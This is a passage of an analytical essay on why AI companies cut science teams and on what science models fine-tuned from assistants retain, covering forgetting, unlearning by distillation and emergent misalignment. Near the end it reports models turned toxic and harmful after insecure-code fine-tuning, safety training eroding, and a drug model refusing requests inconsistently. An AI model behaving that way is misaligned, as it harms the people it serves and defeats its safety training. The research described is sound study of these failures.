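*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) examines what happens to a company's other businesses when its main one has a bad year. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which hurt oil companies but had no direct effect on many of their other businesses, such as Mobil's chain of department stores. If such a business invested less in 1986 because its parent had lost money on oil, its budget had depended on the parent's fortunes as well as its own prospects.

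Lamont compared investment in 39 non-oil units of 26 oil companies with the median for their industries. The companies cut investment in these units significantly more than the industry median. The average cut was 1.46 per cent of the unit's sales, and the median cut was 0.95 per cent. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

Calvin Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, disputed the explanation. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, tested whether the companies had really run short of cash. Write I for a company's total investment, I* for what it would like to invest, and F for its cash flow. A company that can't raise money elsewhere invests whichever is smaller:

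I = min(I*, F).

If the oil price created a new shortage, the company had enough cash in 1985, so I₈₅ ≤ F₈₅, and too little in 1986, so I₈₆ = F₈₆. It follows that

I₈₅ − I₈₆ ≤ F₈₅ − F₈₆.

Investment can't have fallen by more than cash flow. If a company wanted to invest 80 and its cash flow dropped from 100 to 60, it would cut investment by 20, which is half the drop in cash flow.

Only 12 of the 26 companies fitted this description. Of the other 14, six had higher cash flow than the year before, seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow had fallen, and one increased investment. DuPont was among the six, and it cut investment by $309 million even though its cash flow rose by over $750 million. Most of the companies had plenty of money in reserve. Their combined cash and liquid securities grew by more than 25 per cent in 1986, to $31.5 billion, and more than half of them bought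 back their own shares. Fina, one of the few that was short of cash, reduced investment in its chemical business by 0.95 per cent of sales, the median for the whole sample.

Schnure concluded that the companies cut investment because they saw fewer good opportunities. His test is better evidence that they weren't short of cash than that fewer opportunities explain the cuts at the non-oil units, because it uses total investment. That total includes drilling, which cheap oil made less attractive at any company. But if he is right about the cash, a parent company can cut a business it has been supporting without being short of money.

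### The end of the AlphaFold team

Alphabet in 2026 was more like the companies Schnure described. Its second-quarter revenue rose 24 per cent to $120 billion, and cloud revenue rose 82 per cent, according to Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026). Free cash flow was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004, but this was due to Alphabet's own spending plans. As recently as March, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) said Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue speculative research without worrying as much about revenue.

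Google's Gemini 3 briefly led the field in November 2025 before Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google promised in May 2026 to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, then missed that date and another in mid-July. Engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding while it defended its search business and competed with ChatGPT. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke to hundreds of employees in April and urged DeepMind to move faster. Brin had also been telling key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. He holds no executive title but owns a lot of Alphabet stock. His pressure fits Scharfstein's finding that conglomerates protect weak divisions less when the people in charge own more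 of the company.

At the end of July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind confirmed that it had reassigned the researchers. Some now worked on Gemini-based projects, some on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and others had transferred to Isomorphic Labs.

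John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold 2. Early in 2026, he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined "Code Strike", a team Google had set up to improve its AI's coding, where it was behind its rivals. Of all the reported moves, this transfer shows most plainly that the assistant's troubles drew people away from science. In June, Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, where Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, were to join him.

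Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that for nine years the laboratory had focused on "grand challenges" and set a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he added. DeepMind now also builds Gemini-powered systems meant to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. These systems may well be good for science, but unlike AlphaFold, they contain Gemini's model of people. DeepMind broke no commitment by building them, because it had never promised to keep models of people out of its science systems.

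### Why a cheap project can still lose its staff

The 17 people assumed earlier for AlphaFold 2 would have cost Google $6.8 million a year. What Google gives up by keeping them on proteins depends on what else they could do, not on that figure.

Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, earned $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $123 billion a year. If those 17 people could raise that revenue by, for illustration, 0.1%, they would bring in $123 million a year, 18 times their salaries, though not all of it would be profit. The real cost of a science project includes what its staff could earn the company elsewhere, so it can rise steeply when the assistant is in trouble, even if the project's own bills stay the same. A project that covers its incremental cost one year may not cover it the next.

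Google's spending on individual researchers supports the same conclusion. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, back from the start-up Character.AI, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. That is 135 times the estimated cost of AlphaFold 2. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return.

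Chips are also scarce, and Cai reported tension between DeepMind and Google's cloud division over the supply of TPUs. The shortage is a small threat to systems that need as little compute to train as AlphaFold 2, but a serious one to a general scientific reasoner of the kind Hubinger proposed.

### Had AlphaFold already done its job?

Some scientists are not alarmed by the break-up. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP competition, told Scientific American that DeepMind had picked protein structure because it offered a clean test of success. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same. The public database and the prediction server are still available. Moult doubts that the break-up will slow the field, because other groups now do this work too.

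The timing also makes it harder to attribute the moves to pressure. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of them had happened more than a year earlier. Those moves came before Gemini 3 took the lead, so the slump of 2026 can't have caused them. But Google had been under pressure from ChatGPT since late 2022, and The Decoder reported that most of the reassignments happened within the past year. The two accounts are compatible if the team shrank gradually, with the transfers to Code Strike near the end.

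The departures also show little about support for science. AlphaFold 2's paper appeared in 2021 and AlphaFold 3's in 2024. Losing a quarter of a group works out to about 6 per cent a year over the five years since the first paper, or 13 per cent a year over the two years since the second. Neither rate is unusual in the technology industry. Employees gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including exhaustion and the chance to own shares in a rival before it went public. Some said they had resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Google told Axios that it was losing a smaller share of its AI staff than a year earlier (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026).

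AlphaFold had finished a benchmark but left much of biology unsolved. Moult listed open problems, such as predicting how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. A university department built around proteins would have worked on these next. DeepMind left part of the remaining work to Isomorphic, which serves drug companies, and moved other researchers to new subjects.

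Releasing AlphaFold for free may have made the project harder to defend. Scientific American reported that Hassabis's decision to give it away caused friction inside Google because it brought the company prestige but little direct revenue. More than two million scientists have used AlphaFold 2, according to The Next Web, but they had no say in who worked on it and lacked the leverage of paying customers, who can threaten to leave.

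Google sent AlphaFold researchers to the enzyme, fusion and genomics projects, which is the best evidence for the kinder interpretation. It wouldn't have done so if it had only wanted everyone to work on Gemini. Some of these projects may also produce restricted systems, since enzymes and hot plasma can be modelled from physical data.

### A change of leadership

On 5 August 2026, about a week after the report on AlphaFold, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to run Isomorphic. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that his main concern was "delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap". Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left the same day with several colleagues to found a company called Discovery Loop.

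Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out. He had been handing over his duties for about a year and took little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Axios expected the new role to let him focus more on science. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research autonomy.

But Hassabis, the laboratory's best-known scientist, had also been able to assign people to work on proteins and defend that decision to Google's management. Cai reported that Hassabis had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Some employees who reported to the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini,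 and Google didn't immediately tell them what would happen to their projects.

Scharfstein and Stein hold that a self-interested chief executive will generally still want her divisions to be valuable, but they mention an exception. She may have "pet" projects, which give her far more satisfaction than their value to the company would justify. Hassabis ran a laboratory, not all of Google, but something similar may have protected AlphaFold. A leader can support such a project generously and patiently, but that support can end when the leader changes jobs.

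Google has since released Gemini 4. If the science groups lent people to work on the assistant only because of an emergency, some of them should now return. If Kohli's description of the strategy is accurate, most will stay on it, and DeepMind's new science will increasingly depend on Gemini.

### OpenAI for Science

OpenAI announced a group called OpenAI for Science in September 2025, under its former product chief, Kevin Weil. In January 2026 the group launched Prism, a web application that helped scientists work with AI. On 17 April, about seven months after the group began, Weil announced that he was leaving and that it was "being decentralized into other research teams", as WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reported.

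OpenAI was also closing Prism. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reports that Prism's team of about ten joined Codex, the company's coding product, which OpenAI planned to combine with other applications in a single "super app". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) describes a reorganisation of all the company's products, not just those for science, and the head of Sora, its video generator, left on the same day as Weil. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, had projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and was testing advertisements to find a sustainable source of revenue.

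OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, the day before Weil left. The model outlasted the group. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the companies it was working with, and announces that qualified organisations around the world could use the model from September and that published prices would apply from October.

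OpenAI dispersed a group with a broad scientific mission and kept a product that drug companies would pay for. This is weak evidence about restricted science systems, because OpenAI for Science wasn't trying to build any. Prism gave scientists access to a general assistant, and GPT-Rosalind is a language model. But the episode suggests that a loss-making assistant company can keep funding a science product that uses its main model and has identifiable buyers, since that is fairly easy to justify to investors. It would be much harder to justify a separate network that doesn't use language and is years away from its first customer.

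### Meta's protein team

Meta did have a restricted system, a family of models called ESM that its researchers trained on protein sequences, much as other teams train language models on text. In November 2022 the researchers released predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins, mostly from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. The structure predictor, ESMFold, was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster, because it didn't have to search for related sequences first.

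Meta laid off the team, about a dozen people, in the spring of 2023. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company was turning away from purely scientific projects towards AI that could make money. Meta's profit had fallen by 41 per cent in 2022, to $23.2 billion, when advertising weakened and it was spending heavily on virtual reality. At $400,000 each, a dozen researchers would cost $4.8 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of that profit.

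Advertising paid for ESM, as it had for AlphaFold 2. Meta didn't launch its assistant until September 2023, and the plan to build one competed with ESM for that money. A hybrid developer may therefore be most likely to drop its science while it is trying to establish an assistant and has no profits from it yet.

Several of the researchers went on to found EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million from investors in 2024 and trained a much larger protein model. In November 2025 its team joined Biohub, a research organisation financed by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. Zuckerberg's charity now pays for a line of research that Meta dropped. Because the charity has no assistant to sell and no quarterly results to report, it may support this work more steadily than Meta did.

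### Projects that kept their support

DeepMind kept producing new restricted systems while it broke up the AlphaFold team. In June 2025 it introduced AlphaGenome, which reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene will be in a particular tissue. Researchers can change one letter and see how the predictions change, to help judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. AlphaGenome learned from DNA and from experiments on cells and, like AlphaFold, contains no psychology. DeepMind published the full paper in January 2026 and released the weights to academic researchers.

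According to DeepMind, training one AlphaGenome model took four hours and half the compute of its predecessor, Enformer. A project like this barely competes with Gemini for chips. But it does need skilled people, and DeepMind sent former AlphaFold researchers to fields including genomics.

Microsoft's record is longer. It set up a research group called AI for Science in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it going while it built its Copilot assistants and laid off tens of thousands of employees elsewhere. In 2025 the group published MatterGen, which proposes new crystals with properties the user specifies, and Aurora, which forecasts weather and air pollution. Both were trained on physical data. But Microsoft earns most of its money from business software and cloud computing, and at first it relied on OpenAI for the models behind Copilot, so it had less need to move its own scientists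 to work on an assistant. The group's publications also don't show whether its budget was growing.

AlphaEvolve is protected in a different way, because it probably saves Google more money than it costs. A crisis at Gemini would therefore give Google a reason to use it more. Few restricted systems could rely on this, because most work in biology and chemistry does not save a software company money in this way.

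### Bell Labs

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) is the most famous example of a business paying for basic science. Its Bell Laboratories, founded in 1925, invented the transistor in 1947 and for decades did physics research with no immediate use in telephones. AT&T's local telephone companies paid their parent a small share of their revenue, and AT&T spent part of that money on research. Regulators let the local companies count the payment as a cost of providing telephone service, so subscribers covered it in their bills.

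This arrangement lasted for about sixty years, far longer than any like it in AI. It was unusually secure because AT&T had a near-monopoly and the payment followed a formula, so a bad year for the telephone business didn't reopen the question of whether to fund physics research. A legal settlement in 1956 also required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge, which let other companies build on the transistor, as academic groups later built on AlphaFold.

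The government broke up AT&T in 1984, and the company's long-distance business had to compete on price. Bell Labs passed to Lucent, an equipment maker, in 1996, and Lucent suffered badly when the telecommunications boom collapsed a few years later. In 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, stopped doing basic physics research. Research had continued for years after the monopoly ended, but without a guaranteed income, the lab's owners came to treat it as an expense they could cut.

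Assistant companies today are closer to AT&T after its 1984 breakup, because their customers can switch easily and aren't required to pay for science. Google's search advertising business was closer to AT&T before the breakup, and it funded DeepMind for several years without pressing for quick returns. But Google funded the laboratory by choice and could reassign its researchers whenever it wanted.

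### How much can so few cases show?

Companies broke up three of the five recent science efforts described here: the AlphaFold team, OpenAI for Science and Meta's protein team. AlphaGenome and Microsoft's AI for Science kept their support. The share of such groups that developers eventually break up may well be lower than three in five, because these five aren't a random sample. Newspapers are more likely to report the end of a Nobel-winning team than the renewal of a small group's budget. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent.

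It is also hard to separate causes in these cases. Lamont had data on 39 units, figures for other firms in the same industries and a sudden fall in the oil price to study, but Schnure could still dispute his explanation. Nobody outside Google knows whether the AlphaFold team would have stayed together if Gemini had been ahead. A better test would be a science group that is far from its goal when the assistant runs into trouble. DeepMind's fusion and enzyme projects may provide such a test.

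Large profits didn't protect the teams at Alphabet and Meta, and neither did the teams' low cost, since the savings were negligible at both companies. The companies wanted the people or management's attention for something else. Assistant revenue would not remove that conflict and could make it worse, because the more a company depends on its assistant, the more it needs its best researchers working on it when a rival gets ahead.

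Team break-ups have harmed the science less than they have harmed the teams. The AlphaFold database and server still work, outside groups have rebuilt most of AlphaFold 3, and Meta's researchers found other backers. AlphaFold also had support when it most needed it, in the two years before anyone knew the method would work. Temporary support may be enough for a narrow system that takes a few years and tens of millions of dollars to build, provided the developer publishes what it has learned.

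A general scientific reasoner without a model of people would need support for much longer, perhaps a decade, and could cost billions of dollars. It would need the same chips and many of the same researchers as the assistant. Over ten years the assistant would almost certainly fall behind, as Gemini did within months of leading the field. Each time that happened, managers could choose the cheaper option of adapting the existing assistant to scientific work.

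## What does a science model keep from an assistant's weights?

A science model that starts from an assistant's weights probably keeps much of what the assistant learned about people, even after it stops writing about them. Further training changes what a model writes much faster than it erases the knowledge behind the old behaviour. The evidence comes mostly from small models that had learned languages, facts or arithmetic, and none of the experiments measured how much knowledge of psychology a large science model keeps.

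### What a developer saves

Gemma is a family of language models that anyone can download, and Google builds it with the same technology as Gemini. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025), in *TxGemma*, adapted it for drug development. The largest version has 27 billion weights. Google had trained the original on 13 trillion tokens, and the drug training added 67 billion. At six operations per weight per token, the two stages took:

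- original training: 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- drug training: 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (67 × 10⁹) = 1.1 × 10²² operations

The drug training therefore used about 0.5 per cent as much computing as the original training. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips, it cost $12,000 to $60,000, compared with $2.3 million to $12 million for the original.

A few million dollars matters little to Google, but the same ratio would matter a great deal for a frontier assistant. At that ratio, a developer that had spent $800 million training an assistant could adapt it to science for about $4 million, while a general scientific reasoner built from scratch might cost as much as the assistant did.

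The developer also saves on engineering. Van Dijk and Perozzi's model of living cells leaves Gemma's architecture unchanged, so it can use existing language-model software and infrastructure (*Teaching machines the language of biology*, 2025).

### Four science models built this way

| Model | Starting point | Further training | Does it still converse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4b micro | A scaled-down GPT-4o | Mostly protein sequences, with some biological text and 3D structures | OpenAI doesn't say |
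| GPT-Rosalind | Apparently OpenAI's GPT-5 line | Life sciences; OpenAI gives few details | Yes |
| C2S-Scale 27B | Gemma 2 27B | Gene activity in 57 million cells, with labels and scientific text | Yes, about cells |
| TxGemma 27B, Predict version | Gemma 2 27B | 7 million questions about drugs, proteins and diseases | Yes, but badly |
| TxGemma 27B, Chat version | Gemma 2 27B | The same questions, mixed with general instructions | Yes |

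OpenAI made GPT-4b micro to design proteins with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing and whose investors include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), the company started from GPT-4o's weights to use the knowledge already in GPT models. Researchers can describe a protein to the model in words, give it related proteins, and ask for a new sequence with particular properties.

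Retro's results with the model are impressive, but they don't show how much GPT-4o's weights contributed, because OpenAI gives no comparison with a similar model trained from scratch. Retro wanted better versions of the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, because the natural versions typically convert fewer than 0.1 per cent of cells. More than 30 per cent of the model's tested designs for one factor, SOX2, beat the natural protein at switching on stem-cell markers, whereas fewer than 10 per cent succeed in a typical screen. These designs differed from natural SOX2 by an average of more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. For a second factor, KLF4, nearly half of the designs improved on the best results from the SOX2 screen. An earlier attempt by experts had produced one success in 19. The redesigned proteins raised the markers more than 50-fold.

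GPT-Rosalind can still hold a conversation, since approved customers can use it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes the updated model as combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with stronger knowledge of drug discovery. That suggests it shares GPT-5.5's weights, though OpenAI doesn't state this outright. In a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, the original version predicted the function of unpublished RNA sequences, and the best of its ten attempts beat more than 95 per cent of 57 earlier scores by human experts.

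The updated GPT-Rosalind improves only modestly on the general model, GPT-5.5. It scored 27.5 per cent on OpenAI's medicinal chemistry benchmark, against 25.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 21.6 per cent against 20.4 on a genomics benchmark. The gap was wider on questions about real laboratory procedures, at 63.2 per cent against 55.8. GPT-5.5 already achieved most of GPT-Rosalind's score on each test, so a large part of GPT-Rosalind's value probably comes from the general model.

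C2S-Scale, from Google and Yale University, analyses gene activity in individual cells. A program lists the names of a cell's genes from most to least active, and the language model reads this list as a "cell sentence". Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* that this format lets the model use what it had already learned about those genes from ordinary text.

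*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes C2S-Scale's best-known result. The immune system often overlooks tumours that display too few fragments of their own proteins. The researchers simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and used C2S-Scale to predict which ones would increase this display only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. One of the predicted drugs was silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory cells of a type absent from the training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display and a low dose of interferon increased it slightly, but the two together increased it by about 50 per cent.

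C2S-Scale can answer questions about cells in plain English and summarise a dataset in the style of a scientific abstract. However, according to vandijklab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, the model's developers don't guarantee its performance on prompts that differ greatly from the training format.

TxGemma's Predict version predicts properties such as whether a molecule can cross from the blood into the brain. It beat the best specialised models on 26 of 66 tasks and came within 10 per cent of them on another 24. But MolE, which is not a language model and represents molecules as graphs of atoms, fell within TxGemma's margin of error on 15 of 22 shared tasks and did better on the other seven. For such tasks, a developer could train a model without human text and lose little or no performance.

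Google's previous drug model could not converse, and Wang and colleagues thought this limited its value to scientists, who want to ask why a drug might fail. They therefore trained the Chat version of the new model on 30 per cent drug data and 70 per cent general instructions. It was typically 11 per cent worse than the Predict version at the drug tasks, but it could explain its answers. If customers want explanations, a developer has a commercial reason to keep a model of people in a science product.

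### Does narrow training erase what was there?

The Predict version seems to have lost a lot of knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that include law, history and mathematics. Gemma scored 75.4 per cent, the Chat version 73.9 and the Predict version 53.6. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25. The Predict version's margin over guessing was therefore 57 per cent of Gemma's.

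A lower score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it has stopped using it to answer questions. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the model has often just stopped using it, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using artificial tasks whose rules they controlled. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities, and a few steps of relevant training revived them. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that appeared to have lost their mathematical ability regained it after training that taught them only how to format answers.

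Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured a model's output separately from its internal representations. They invented a grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways and trained a small transformer on it. They then continued training on text that used only three of the six. At first, about half of the expansions in the model's output were ones no longer in the training text, but that share soon fell almost to zero.

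But the model could still process the missing expansions. When one appeared in the input, the network represented it in nearly the same way as an expansion with the same meaning, and it predicted what came next almost as well as possible. This ability declined only after training for orders of magnitude longer. Similarly, a science model might use retained information about people to interpret a scientist's request, even if it never writes a sentence about them.

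The two kinds of forgetting have different causes. Each training step moves the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η. Steps that suppress a behaviour keep pushing in the same direction, so after t steps the weights have moved by about ηt. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of internal knowledge to random variation between steps. Random movements partly cancel, so they add up to only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

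t ≈ D/η for suppression, and t ≈ (D/η)² for erasure.

Halving the learning rate doubles the time needed to suppress a behaviour but quadruples the time needed to erase the knowledge behind it. Experiments at three learning rates fitted this pattern. A developer that fine-tunes at a low learning rate to preserve an assistant's knowledge of biology will therefore also tend to preserve its knowledge of people.

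Luo and colleagues repeated the test on an eight-layer transformer that had learned English and French. During further training on English alone, it stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. Adding French back to the training data at that stage restored the model's French immediately. After about a hundred steps, its internal knowledge of French began to degrade, and relearning became much harder. Long fine-tuning can therefore erase knowledge, at least in a small model. They also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on particular styles of code formatting, and found the same separation between lost output and lost knowledge only in some cases.

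Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied how facts can disappear from a model's answers without disappearing from its weights. They taught a small transformer biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on other invented people whose hometowns and employers came from only half of the possible answers. Recall of old facts from the other half collapsed. For each old fact, the researchers compared the model's scores for the possible answers before and after this training, and split the change into two parts:

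change in scores = c + v.

Here c is the average change across all old facts of the same kind, such as hometowns, and v is the part of the change specific to one fact. Because c pushes the model toward answers that are common in the new data, it hides many old facts at once. When the researchers subtracted c, the model again recalled the old facts almost perfectly, except for a slow, lasting decline caused by v.

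The researchers found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights trained on real text. Fine-tuning it on new facts lowered its recall of facts it had learned earlier. When they removed the largest component of the change to each weight matrix, most of the lost recall returned. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

Larger models may keep even more. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting when developers continue training a general model on one domain, and slightly less in bigger models. TxGemma's Predict version lost more than that on MMLU, perhaps because it was trained with 12 passes over questions in a fixed format. Some of its general knowledge may really be gone. The questions were in English, so training favored keeping its English, but not necessarily the psychology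 it had learned from the same text as its English. Neither its exam score nor its poor conversation shows how much of that psychology is left.

### Removing knowledge on purpose

A developer could try to remove the knowledge, which researchers call *unlearning*. Most methods train a model to perform badly on examples of the unwanted ability while still performing well on everything else, but brief retraining often brings the ability back.

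Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a better method would solve this. They trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. Judged by behaviour, this is as good a result as unlearning could achieve.

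When the researchers taught both models Korean, however, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights had kept something useful. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Tests on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

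A developer would struggle to certify a restricted system by questioning it, because two models can give the same answers while only one of them could easily recover the unwanted ability. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal relies on inspecting the network's internals for this kind of reason, and the inspection would have to find knowledge that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal.

A developer doesn't normally have an ideal model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing Korean in the bilingual model with each of three standard unlearning methods, then distilling each result into a fresh network. The fresh networks resisted relearning Korean far better than the models they had copied, and some came close to a model that had never seen Korean. A student learns from its teacher's output, so a teacher that no longer produces Korean gives it little to learn Korean from. Whether that output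 can carry other traits unnoticed is a separate problem.

Distilling into a fresh network is expensive, because it amounts to training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, that damages the old weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(suppressed) + αβN,

where θ(suppressed) stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0 the weights stay as they were, and a higher α destroys more of them. More damage made the removal more robust and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

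Ordinary fine-tuning saved more than 99 per cent of the original training cost in TxGemma's case, whereas robust removal would save only 20 to 40 per cent. If the same proportions held for an $800 million assistant, removal would cost $480 million to $640 million. A smaller science model would cost less to distil, but the developer would still lose most of the advantage of starting from the assistant's weights.

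In their largest test, Lee and colleagues used UNDO to try to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights. UNDO made relearning harder, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original training. A large developer could afford to do more distillation.

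Knowledge of people would probably be harder to remove than Korean. A developer can collect samples of Korean, but knowledge of people has no clear boundary in text. Clinical trial reports describe why patients dropped out, and scientists write methods sections with sceptical readers in mind. Filtering the text before training would be difficult for the same reason. In the arithmetic tests, one unlearning method left the model with 62 per cent accuracy at the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, compared with 80 per cent for the best method. Models distilled from the less accurate model also relearned what had been removed more easily. A model that must read scientific papers may lose even more of its useful ability if its developer tries to remove everything the papers reveal about people.

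### Insecure code and behaviour towards people

An assistant's weights also hold its habits in dealing with people, and technical training can change these too. Betley and colleagues discovered a case of this in 2025, known as *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned assistants on programming requests paired with answers with security holes, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a selected set of open-ended questions, GPT-4o gave such answers about a fifth of the time after this training, and never before it.

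In control experiments, Betley and colleagues found that this effect did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the request said was for teaching. The teaching examples had much the same technical content, but a programmer who gives an unsuspecting customer insecure code is careless or malicious, while one who gives it to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of person who would write such answers and applied it to other subjects.

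Later work at OpenAI supports this reading. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made harmful answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. If this reading is correct, the model needed its knowledge of human characters to generalise from bad code to bad behaviour.

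A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning erodes an assistant's safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as erosion, and Jain and colleagues had already warned that training on a seemingly unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. Erosion may well contribute, but it doesn't easily explain why the secure code and the teaching examples had no such effect, since training on them also changed the weights.

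These results show that technical training can change a model's social behaviour when both depend on the same weights. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on science should test how the new model treats people, even if its customers will ask only about molecules. The results don't show that all technical training is dangerous. Protein sequences are probably more like the secure code than the insecure code, because they contain no evidence about whether their author is honest. A dataset of careless medical advice would be riskier.

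A science model can also keep an assistant's social habits, such as refusing requests, and apply them inconsistently. When Wang and colleagues asked TxGemma's Chat version to explain a prediction about whether a clinical trial would win approval, it declined and directed them to other sources. But when they asked it to give its reasoning before the prediction, it did.

### Knowledge, skill and willingness

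Knowledge of what would persuade a chemist, the skill to write a persuasive report, and the willingness to mislead are separate properties of a model. Emergent misalignment is a change in willingness. Training on insecure code presumably taught the models nothing new about human psychology, but it made them more willing to use their existing knowledge in harmful ways. TxGemma's Predict version lost some conversational skill, which is weak evidence about its knowledge or willingness.

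Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep the knowledge itself out of the system. An assistant's safety training mostly changes what the model is willing to do, teaching it to refuse harmful requests and to be honest. Fine-tuning for science could weaken that training while leaving the knowledge in place. The resulting model would look more specialised than the original assistant but be less safe in this respect. None of the four science models is known to have changed this way, but their restricted subject matter doesn't rule it out.

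The danger also depends on what the model produces and who checks it. GPT-4b micro proposes proteins, which scientists can test by seeing whether a cell culture responds. C2S-Scale's prediction about silmitasertib was tested in a similar way. GPT-Rosalind also proposes hypotheses and experimental plans, and scientists have to judge many of these by reading them before anyone spends money on an experiment. Those scientists are in much the same position as Kumar and Garrabrant's transit engineers. OpenAI also has an incentive to improve how the model communicates with them, since communication is one of the six areas of work in the benchmark it designed to guide GPT-Rosalind's development.

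## Can an assistant's traits pass to a science model through training data?

An assistant's traits can pass to a science model through training data even if the developer keeps the two models' weights separate. In that case, the main risk is that the science model learns traits that are visible in the assistant's text. Traits can also pass through data that show no sign of them, but the effect is strong only when both models come from the same base model.

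Developers let assistants write training data because people are slow and expensive. DeepMind, for example, had Gemini translate AlphaProof's practice problems.

### Open and hidden transfer

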